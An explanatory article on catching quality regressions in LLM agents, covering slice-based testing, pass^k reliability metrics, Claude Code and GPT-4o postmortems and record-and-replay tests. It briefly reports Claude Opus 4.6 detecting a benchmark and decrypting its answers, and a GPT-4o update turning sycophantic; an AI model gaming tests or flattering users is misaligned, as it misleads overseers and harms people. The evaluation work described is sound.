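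Different models can also get worse in different areas. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two open model families on 2,000 exam questions. Both families improved overall, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) grouped the faults in generated Python code by type. Readability and maintainability were fairly stable across the updates tested, but GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on missing imports and declarations.

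### How CASPER finds and ranks slices

A team has to decide which cases belong together. The GitHub discussions already had labels for topic and severity, and the ordering agent had components with clear boundaries, but many suites have neither. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose a method that forms slices from an agent's logs and then estimates which slices a change has made worse. They tested it on mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, with the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

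The old version of the agent first attempts all 500 tasks. A program then assigns each step in the logs to a phase, such as exploring the code, reproducing the fault, editing or testing, and calculates ten measurements for each task. These include the share of steps spent on testing, how often the agent's tests failed, how far its edits were concentrated in one file, and how many of the files in the accepted human fix it also edited. Each slice contains tasks with similar measurements, meaning the agent approached them in a similar way, even if their subjects have little in common.

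CASPER next uses an evolutionary algorithm to divide the tasks into slices. It starts with around a hundred random divisions and improves them over thousands of rounds by combining the better ones and making small random changes. A good division meets three criteria:

- the tasks within a slice mostly have the same verdict, either pass or fail
- their measurements are close together
- the slices are far apart from one another

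Each slice must have at least five tasks and at most 16 to 19, depending on the dataset. The algorithm produces a set of divisions that weigh these criteria differently, and CASPER picks a balanced compromise. This produced 52 or 60 slices.

The researchers compared these slices with those from two standard clustering methods, Gaussian mixture models and HDBSCAN. On average, 97% to 98% of the tasks in a CASPER slice had the same verdict, against 74% to 84% for the clustering methods. This comparison favored CASPER, which searched for slices with matching verdicts, while the clustering methods grouped tasks only by their measurements. CASPER did better than both methods on similarity of measurements in two of the three datasets, and worse than Gaussian mixture models in the third.

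After a change, the new version of the agent attempts one to four tasks from each slice. CASPER's classifier, trained on earlier changes with known outcomes, then labels each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged, based on how the failure rate moved among the sampled tasks and how much of the slice they represent. A statistical model that has learned which log measurements accompany success also scores the sampled tasks before and after the change. CASPER lists regressed slices first, then improved ones, then unchanged ones. Within each label, the slices whose scores moved most come first.

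The researchers tried this on two model changes and two prompt changes. They measured how quickly a developer working down the list would find the regressed slices, using the area under a curve of regressed slices found against slices inspected. They balanced each test set so that half its slices had regressed, which means a perfect order would score only about 0.75.

| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that got worse | Random order | CASPER, 1 task per slice | CASPER, 4 tasks per slice |
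|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.610 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.409 | 0.468 | 0.598 |
| New wording for submitting work | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Tool calls instead of text commands | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.426 | 0.543 | 0.613 |

In the last row, the agent solved far more tasks after the change, but a fifth of the slices still got worse, which supports the general argument for slices. CASPER beat random order on all four changes, by 8% to 49% depending on the change and the number of tasks sampled.

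Random order is a weak baseline, though. With four tasks per slice, CASPER already has new results for more than 40% of the suite. A slice in which every task failed before the change can't get worse, so listing the previously successful slices first should also beat random order. Muse and colleagues did not test that. For each change, they also reported the best of 12 variants of their method. They ran each version once and counted a slice as regressed if even one more task failed than before. An unchanged coding agent's score can vary by several points between runs, so some of these regressions are probably noise.

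The CASPER paper tests the method only on software issue resolution, and using it elsewhere would require new measurements. A refund agent, for instance, has no accepted human fix to compare files with. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a 2026 study of multiple-choice and mathematics questions, gives another reason for caution because it found no universal signal for which individual answers get worse when a model is updated. Slices that people define by requirement, such as "identity checks", are less sophisticated, but a developer knows what a failure in one means.

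### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass rates also leave open how reliable a product has to be when it does the same task repeatedly. Two measures with confusingly similar names deal with this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials passes, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ pass. If each trial passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

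For an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the project's tests. The refund agent needs pass^k, because a customer who gets a wrong refund isn't helped by a success on another attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for this kind of product.

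The gap between the two is large in practice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%.

A developer can estimate both measures from a larger number of trials. If a case passes $c$ times in $n$ trials, the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

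where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials out of $n$. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only passes. With 15 passes in 20 trials, there are 1,140 groups of three, of which 455 contain only passes, so pass^3 is about 40%. Simply cubing the observed 75% gives 42%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

A developer has to calculate pass^k for each case before averaging. Suppose one case always passes and another passes half the time. Their average pass rate is 75%, and their average pass^3 is 56%. Cubing the average pass rate would give 42%, which is too low because all the unreliability is in one case. These formulas, like the earlier count of consecutive passes, assume that trials don't affect one another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k often deviates from $p^k$ in practice, and *Dependable Long-Horizon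 LLM Agents* (2026) places a similar condition on the estimates.

### Failures that an average should not excuse

Supporters of the first view can partly answer the calculation about 50 cases, because by Anthropic's standard a case that passes only 95% of the time doesn't yet belong in a regression suite. But a gate with 50 cases that each pass 99% of the time still blocks two in five harmless changes.

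Their better argument is that some failures are unacceptable even once. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but introduces a 4% regression on a rule such as not leaking personal data. The overall score improves, but anyone responsible for the system would stop the release. Scoring each slice separately doesn't fully solve this. If 20 cases test for leaks and the slice has to reach 95%, the agent can leak one customer's data in every test run and still pass.

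*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) shows how this can happen. Its gate requires 80% of cases to succeed at their task and 95% to pass on safety. The paper describes the safety threshold as near-zero tolerance and justifies the remaining 5% on the grounds that some requests are borderline. But the threshold counts borderline requests and clear violations the same way, so the gate could pass with a few of either. A separate rule for clear violations would remove the problem.

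A suite can hold both kinds of rule. In Song's method, each requirement has an identifier, and every test refers to the requirement it checks. Safety rules, and rules about when the agent must decline to act, require a pass^k of 100%, meaning that every trial of every case passes. Quality rules require at least 95%. If a grader can't reach a verdict on a trial, the trial counts as a failure under a safety rule. Under a quality rule, it is left out of the pass rate and reported separately. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar order of priorities, setting strict limits on violations first and improving success rate, speed and cost only within those limits.

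For the refund agent, the suite might look like this:

| Requirement | Scored by | The gate blocks the change if |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check comes before any refund | trial | any trial fails |
| No customer sees another customer's data | trial | any trial fails |
| Refunds above 100 euros go to a human | trial | any trial fails |
| Delivery questions get a correct answer | slice of 40 cases | the pass rate falls below the baseline by more than a set margin |
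| No needless requests for identification | slice of 20 cases | the pass rate falls below the baseline by more than a set margin |

The strict rules can still block a harmless change, because a rare fault already in the baseline may show up in that run. The block is justified, since the agent did break the rule, but the developer should also run the baseline before blaming the change. Strict rules are practical only if there are few of them and the agent almost never breaks them. If five cases run ten times each and each trial has a 99.9% chance of passing, the gate lets through 95% of harmless changes. At 99%, it lets through only 60.5%, as before. Enforcing a rule in code, as with the refund tool, is the surest way to reach such high pass rates.

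False alarms also accumulate across slices. If a suite has 20 independent slices and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm in 64% of runs. A wider margin makes false alarms rarer but lets more real declines through, and the right width depends on the number of trials behind each pass rate.

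## The third view: only real use shows whether quality has fallen

Pass rates and slices measure how an application does on the cases in its suite. If the refund agent begins to mishandle orders paid for with two gift cards, and no case involves a gift card, the pass rate on every slice can stay the same while customers lose money. People who hold the third view think such gaps are unavoidable, because real use includes situations that the suite's writers didn't think of. They put more trust in user complaints, daily use by the company's own staff (dogfooding), monitoring of live conversations, and releasing each change to a few users first.

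Ordinary software has less of this problem. In O'Reilly's *Evals are not all you need*, Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam give the example of a hotel booking site. Customers pick dates from a calendar and a city from a list, so engineers can anticipate almost every path, but a customer can write anything to a refund agent. Ben Hylak of Raindrop, which sells monitoring for agents, thinks prepared pairs of inputs and expected outputs become less adequate as agents grow more capable and conversations get longer. ZenML's *Building reliable AI agents through production monitoring and intent discovery* summarises the talk in which he argues this.

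Test cases also differ from real requests in ways that are hard to remove. In *Eval Theatre*, a blog post on the dispute over evals (practitioners' word for such tests), Steve (2026) points out that test inputs are cleaner than real ones, and that the people who write them already know what the failure looks like. A capable model may even recognise that it is being tested. On two of the 1,266 questions in the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably in a benchmark, found the source code and decrypted the answers. Steve doubts that this matters much for an ordinary business product.

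### Who holds this view

In 2025, critics of evals could point to Claude Code, a successful agent that its developers had supposedly built without any. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a podcast with the evaluation teachers Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, included a segment on this "no evals" claim. The claim was true at best only before the team began adding tests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team once had fewer evals and relied heavily on staff use. Coding agents suit that approach unusually well because the people who build them use them all day, whereas doctors, as Steve remarks, don't try out a clinical tool between patients.

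Shankar, who published a reply to the critics in 2025, thinks many of them had done evals badly, lost trust in the method and then rejected it entirely. Badam calls the choice between evals and monitoring false. His narrower objection is that it is very hard to build a dataset that covers every way customers will use a product.

Even those who sell monitoring don't reject tests. Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* admits that the company needs evals to change its own product without breaking it, and Hylak (2026), in *Designing Agents*, calls for both testing the whole system and tracking problems in production. Few people, then, defend the third view in its pure form. The practical disagreement is about how much to trust a good test result when users are complaining. Three well-documented declines in quality bear on that question.

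### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the harness, made while the models stayed the same.

The first came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evals showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The team added notices and a selector to show people how to raise the setting, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change the wrong tradeoff. Its evals had detected the decline, but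 it had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also caches the conversation on Anthropic's servers, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity, the cache expires and the servers must process the whole conversation again. To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

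Instead, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current task. It kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

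The faulty code passed human and automated code review, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, automated verification and staff use. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

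Anthropic calls this a corner case, but for some users it was normal. Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions of his own that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he did most of his prompting in such sessions. This supports the third view, because the people who wrote the tests were wrong about typical use. Still, the test is easy to write once someone thinks of idle sessions. It would move the clock forward an hour, send three messages, and check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first. It would need the right display setting, but no judge model or repeated trials.

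The third change was a line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evals the team had chosen. Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, the team ran a broader set of evals and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. This method, called ablation, compares scores with and without a given line, and a higher score without it means the line was doing harm. One of the broader evals showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with one line included, and Anthropic withdrew that line on 20 April.

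This is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the third view. Users noticed that something was wrong, but a prepared suite identified the line, and could have done so before release. Detecting a drop of this size reliably takes a large sample, and one bad result among several evals might be chance, but chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop.

Removing one line at a time can miss harm that two lines cause together. If both require brevity, deleting either leaves the other in force, and the score may not change. Anthropic found that the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. Deleting the limit alone revealed the problem, but developers can't count on that and should also try removing related lines together.

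### What the users' reports were worth

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor evals reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had answered complaints by pointing to the lower default effort. That was one cause, but the caching bug had been another, and the length limit was introduced two days after the report.

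Anthropic says that users who sent specific reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code before reading it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes it gives. Her audit also suggests monitoring how often an agent reads code before editing it, which a program can count without judging whether the edit was good.

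The users who provided this information had already been harmed by the decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports cancelled subscriptions and customers who felt "gaslit" by early suggestions that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%. User reports also depend on someone watching the agent work. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the agent can see it getting worse and correct it, while in an automated pipeline the damage may only appear three tasks later.

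Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evals for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also said that more staff would use the exact public version, and that changes that might reduce intelligence would run for a soak period before a gradual wider release. By July the team had made some progress on this, but when Willison asked if it could be sure that a prompt edit was an improvement, Cat Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". Her team now ranks users' complaints, such as the agent finishing two of five parts of a task and asking whether to continue, and writes evals for them in that order.

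### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from real users misled OpenAI when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evals, which are prepared tests run without users, generally looked good before the release. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions at the same time and compares the results. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

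Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release evals measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The company chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the test and the model's training both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI trains its models by scoring replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on those ratings, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained partly to get good ratings was likely to get them in the test too, whether or not its answers had improved.

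Wider use exposed the problem within days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. No internal test had been as effective, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

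Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let evals and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easy to agree with in hindsight, but letting any tester's unease block a release would also stop many good updates. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes how easily people talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. OpenAI promised changes that reflect both concerns. It said it would add sycophancy evals to its release process and improve its offline evals and A/B tests. It also said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes offer updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.

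### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic had already had a similar experience in August and September 2025, that time because of faults in the systems that run its models. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate two of the faults. McAllister (2025) gives the technical account in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

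From 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

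The low initial share of misrouted requests helps explain why an average would not have moved much. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16%. Tests that bypassed the faulty routing would have shown no fall.

The other two faults appeared in late August and affected how the servers chose the next token. One occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies. The other came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. This fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. Its effects changed with apparently unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and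 fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evals missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only the final answer will miss a mistake the model corrected earlier. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match reports to infrastructure changes.

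The company promised evals that are better at telling a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evals on its production systems, and better tools for investigating feedback. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests and by plans that relied on evals instead. The character check is closer to what he wanted than the evals are, and his criticism has some merit for the compiler fault, which was in a small piece of code with a defined correct result.

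### What each method finds, and who pays

Anthropic's guide to evals compares the main methods and recommends combining them. The table draws on its comparison and on the cases above.

| Method | What it finds best | How soon | Who meets the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suite | Failures that its cases cover | Usually minutes or hours, before release | Nobody outside the team |
| Staff use | Annoyances and behaviour that feels wrong | Days or weeks, before or after release | Staff, if they use the public version |
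| Production monitoring | Changes in measured behaviour across real traffic | After release, once enough traffic has arrived | Users |
| A/B test | Differences in what users do or prefer | Days or weeks | The users who get the worse version |
| User feedback | Severe problems that nobody expected | Anywhere from days to weeks | Users, most of whom never report it |
| Reading traces | Subtle faults and their causes | As fast as people can read | Users, if the traces come from real use |

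Monitoring is most precise when it can check a clear rule. For the refund agent, a short program could scan every live trace and flag each refund made without an earlier identity check. It would catch that failure on the day it began, in requests phrased by real customers. But a developer who had never thought of the rule would not have written the check. For quality in general, monitoring has to rely on indirect signs such as repeated questions or abandoned conversations, and there is usually no known right answer to compare against. Monitoring therefore shares part of the weakness that its supporters see in test suites.

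A/B tests measure outcomes that matter to the business, such as whether customers have to contact the shop again. Both groups use the product at the same time, so a busy season or a news story affects them equally. But the tests don't show why one version did worse, and they use up time and users' patience on ideas that mostly fail. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead it to release an improvement, though around 64% teach it something, for example by catching a regression. Spotify uses evals to decide which ideas to A/B test.

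If the developer waits for complaints, a gradual release protects customers only after the first complaint arrives. Suppose the shop's agent has 2,000 conversations a day, a new fault spoils one in 200, and one in 20 affected customers complains. With a full release, ten customers a day meet the fault and the first complaint arrives after about two days. With a release to 5% of customers, one customer meets the fault every two days and the first complaint takes about 40 days. Roughly 20 customers meet the fault before anyone complains in either case. If the developer then needs two weeks to find the cause and leaves the release as it is, another 140 customers meet the fault with the full release and seven with the 5% release. A developer who checks the traces from the 5% herself can find the fault without waiting for a complaint.

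Supporters of the other two views object that, apart from test suites and some staff use, these methods detect a failure only after it has reached customers, and the Claude Code and GPT-4o cases show that the resulting signals can be as noisy or misleading as a test score. They don't object to using production to find new test cases. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a suite at the video-editing company Descript that was built from real users' projects and gives results less than six hours after a model change. Signs of user dissatisfaction later helped guide the suite. In *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale*, Catasta and Moran (2026) also combine offline and online tests, although their session's description says most teams can't build evals that predict performance in production.

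### Missing tests and insensitive tests

How much the three declines support the third view depends on why the tests failed to prevent them. In some cases, no test covered the behaviour. Nobody had tested several turns after an idle hour in the affected configuration, and OpenAI's release process had no eval for sycophancy. Running the existing tests more times would not have helped. Real use revealed these gaps, but it wasn't the only possible way to find them, since OpenAI's researchers already knew about the risk of sycophancy.

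The token faults were different, because Anthropic's evals tested the models' general ability to answer but weren't sensitive enough to detect occasional errors that the model then recovered from. A developer can improve such evals before release by running more trials, choosing harder cases or checking the text for errors as well as the final answer. The length limit is harder to classify, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its first set of evals lacked the relevant tasks or included too few of them. Either way, a wider suite found the drop without new evidence from users.

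Steve suggests that a team can easily check whether a suite is sensitive enough by restoring a fault they have already fixed, then running the suite to see whether the score changes. For Claude Code, that would mean restoring the length limit. If the score didn't change, a good result from the same suite would be no reason to dismiss later complaints.

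## Can a recorded agent failure be made repeatable?

When a customer reports a failure, the developer usually has the trace of one bad run. According to *Chronicle*, sending the same request again rarely reproduces that run. Outputs can vary, the data may have changed, and a retry or a different next step can change the number of steps.

Some agents often repeat a recorded failure when the task is rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran each task three times at temperature zero. A rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so in 41% of cases. But these systems had failed nearly nine in ten of their original runs, so many of the tasks were probably too hard for them, and a failure that happens almost every time is easy to reproduce. By contrast, a refund agent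 that skips the identity check in one conversation out of ten will repeat the fault in about one rerun out of ten.

A successful rerun can also mislead. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system couldn't extract the weather data and failed. When the researchers simply ran the system again, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but stated that it was relying on general historical patterns. A developer who had edited the prompt between the two runs might have credited the edit for the success.

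Whether a rerun matches the original also depends on whether the tester compares decisions or tool calls. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The model reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, it chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one.

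### Recording a run and playing it back

Programmers have long used record and replay to debug ordinary software. A recorder saves whatever was unpredictable about a run and feeds it back later, so the program takes the same path. *Chronicle*, by the Microsoft engineers Tisha Chawla and Susheem Koul, adapts this technique to agents.

The developer marks each function that makes a model call, a tool call or a routing decision (the choice of which step comes next), because a rerun could diverge there. Chawla and Koul call these points boundaries, and each pass through one a crossing. At each crossing, the recorder saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers crossings separately for each boundary name, so the second model call is agent[2] wherever it falls in the run.

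In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the code between the boundaries runs. This makes no model calls and tests code such as the parser for the model's reply. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs. If the new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original run did, the replay stops with an error. It does not detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same.

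### The oversized trade

In *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) demonstrate the method on an agent that trades shares. A user asks it to sell about $1,000 of a stock priced at about $190, or roughly five shares. The model mistakes the dollar amount for a number of shares and calls the order tool with a quantity of 1,000. The tool sells 1,000 shares for about $190,000, and the model then writes a message to the user. The broker's system returns a success code, so nothing raises an alarm.

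The developer can't guarantee that the model will never misread an amount again, so she adds an order value cap to the tool. Her test asserts that the tool blocks this order. The table compares a cut-point test with one that replaces every step with its recording.

| | Cut-point test | Every step recorded |
|---|---|---|
| agent[1]: the model asks to sell 1,000 shares | from the record | from the record |
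| place_order[1]: the tool handles the order | live | from the record |
| agent[2]: the model writes to the user | live | from the record |
| Verdict on the old tool | fail | fail |
| Verdict on the tool with the cap | pass | fail |

In the cut-point test, the tool receives the recorded request to sell 1,000 shares. The old code sells them, and the new code rejects the request. The other test never runs the tool's code. Its recording contains a completed sale, so the test fails regardless of any change to the tool, including the fix.

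A tool that runs live in a test has real effects, so *Chronicle* recommends pointing destructive tools at a sandbox. The final model call, agent[2], also runs live in this test. The call is free in the demonstration because a simple program stands in for the model, but with a real model every test run would include a paid call whose output varies. The developer can avoid this by serving agent[2] from the record too, since her assertion concerns only the order.

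The test checks the cap but not whether the agent misreads a dollar amount as a number of shares. If the cap were $10,000, an agent asked to sell $50 of the stock could still sell 50 shares for $9,500.

### What the tests caught

Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. In the other five, an agent refunds an amount taken from the order number, sends an invoice in the wrong currency, emails too many people, pays into a substituted account or deletes a production file. For all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. They repeated full replay 20 times and got identical runs.

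They then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and checked whether each one changed a test's verdict. Cut-point tests caught 51 of them, and tests that replaced every step caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, because either the altered code never ran on that input or the guard reached the same decision. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, but the altered tools still blocked the unsafe action. The cut-point tests caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through.

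The 110 show that a single recording covers little. A recorded order of 80 euros would get free delivery whether the shop's code required "more than 50" or "50 or more", so a test built from it would miss the original bug. A developer can copy the recording and edit the amounts to produce cases on both sides of the limit.

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together, so six successes out of six show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in somebody else's agent. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. The simulated model always gives the same reply, so the 20 identical repetitions were to be expected and are not evidence that a recorder captures everything that matters in a real run.

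### What a recording can miss

Replay fails when a step depends on something the recorder did not save, such as a clock or a random-number generator. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs without calling a model. The printed output, the database changes and the verdict all matched the record in 42 runs. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

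Most of the original mismatches were harmless. In 24 of the 29, the only difference was text about when a login token expired. In four others, the output and verdict matched but the database differed, including in its password-reset codes. Those differences would not affect a test that ended there, but they might affect a later step that used one of the codes.

How often replay works varies a lot between settings. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reconstructed 70 of 94 agent runs, and the others printed values that change each time. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) re-executed coding agents' commands in fresh containers and rebuilt 707 of 708 recorded openings exactly. Before relying on traces as tests, a team can replay a few unchanged to see how often replay works for its own agent.

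### Simulated replies and structural tests

A developer can write a fixed model reply herself instead of waiting for a failure to supply one. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. Structural tests combine traces, simulated model replies and assertions about what the trace must contain. They check an agent's components and the connections between them, whereas most agent tests check only the final result.

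One of their two case studies is an assistant for drivers. In one test, scripted replies greet the driver and run a vehicle diagnosis to bring the conversation to the point the developers want to test. The real model then takes over, the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the test checks that the agent booked an appointment with the right details. Another test has a customer report a new phone number and checks that the agent passed it to the right tool. Since neither test checks the wording of the reply, the developers can reuse both in other languages by translating the customer's messages.

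The second case study is an agent that investigates cloud failures. Its tests simulate the tools and keep the model live. The developers script what the tools return, such as the traces left by a deleted network rule, instead of breaking a real cloud account. They then check whether the agent identifies the cause. These tests cover the model and its prompt, so the results can vary between trials. A test with a simulated model and real tools covers the code and gives the same result every time.

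Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and easier testing, but they did not compare teams with and without the method. They also warn that simulating every component leaves no integration to test, as happened in the test that replaced every step of the trade.

There is better evidence that the code around the model needs more tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues examined ten widely used open-source agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026). On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output and caught 34% of the faults the researchers planted in them. Their test generator for such code found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and the agents' developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the paper. Huo and colleagues add that developers often inspect traces by eye while debugging but rarely turn what they check into automated assertions.

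### Why replay cannot test a new prompt

Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the prompt to prevent the oversized trade: "Convert dollar amounts into a number of shares before placing an order." Her cut-point test replays agent[1] from the record, so the reply is still an order for 1,000 shares, whatever the prompt now contains. To find out whether the new sentence works, she has to call the model, and then the reply varies again.

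The usual advice after changing a prompt or tool is to make a new recording. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, has a guide called *integration testing* that warns that tests will fail after such a change. It tells developers to delete the old recordings and run the tests live once. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) also recommends re-recording after significant changes to an agent's instructions, yet it suggests saving money by trying a hundred versions of an agent's configuration against one recording. That can show whether each version runs, but not which has the best prompt, because the replies all come from the original configuration.

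Re-recording is also risky because the new recording is a single trial. If the refund agent still skips the identity check in 10% of conversations, the developer has a 90% chance of recording one in which it does the check. The test then passes on every change until somebody records again, even though the fault remains. She should run enough live trials to confirm the fix, 29 passes in a row in the earlier calculation, before saving one of them as a test of the surrounding code.

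A developer can reduce the cost of reproducing a failure by replaying the recorded steps before it and calling the model live from there. When Luan and colleagues did this without changing anything else, the share of runs that reproduced the failure rose from 68% to 81%. The share of cases in which all three attempts reproduced it rose from 41% to 52%. The gain was largest, about 26 percentage points, when at least nine steps were replayed, but in 71% of cases the failure came so early that only two or three could be. Anything run live could still vary. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay.

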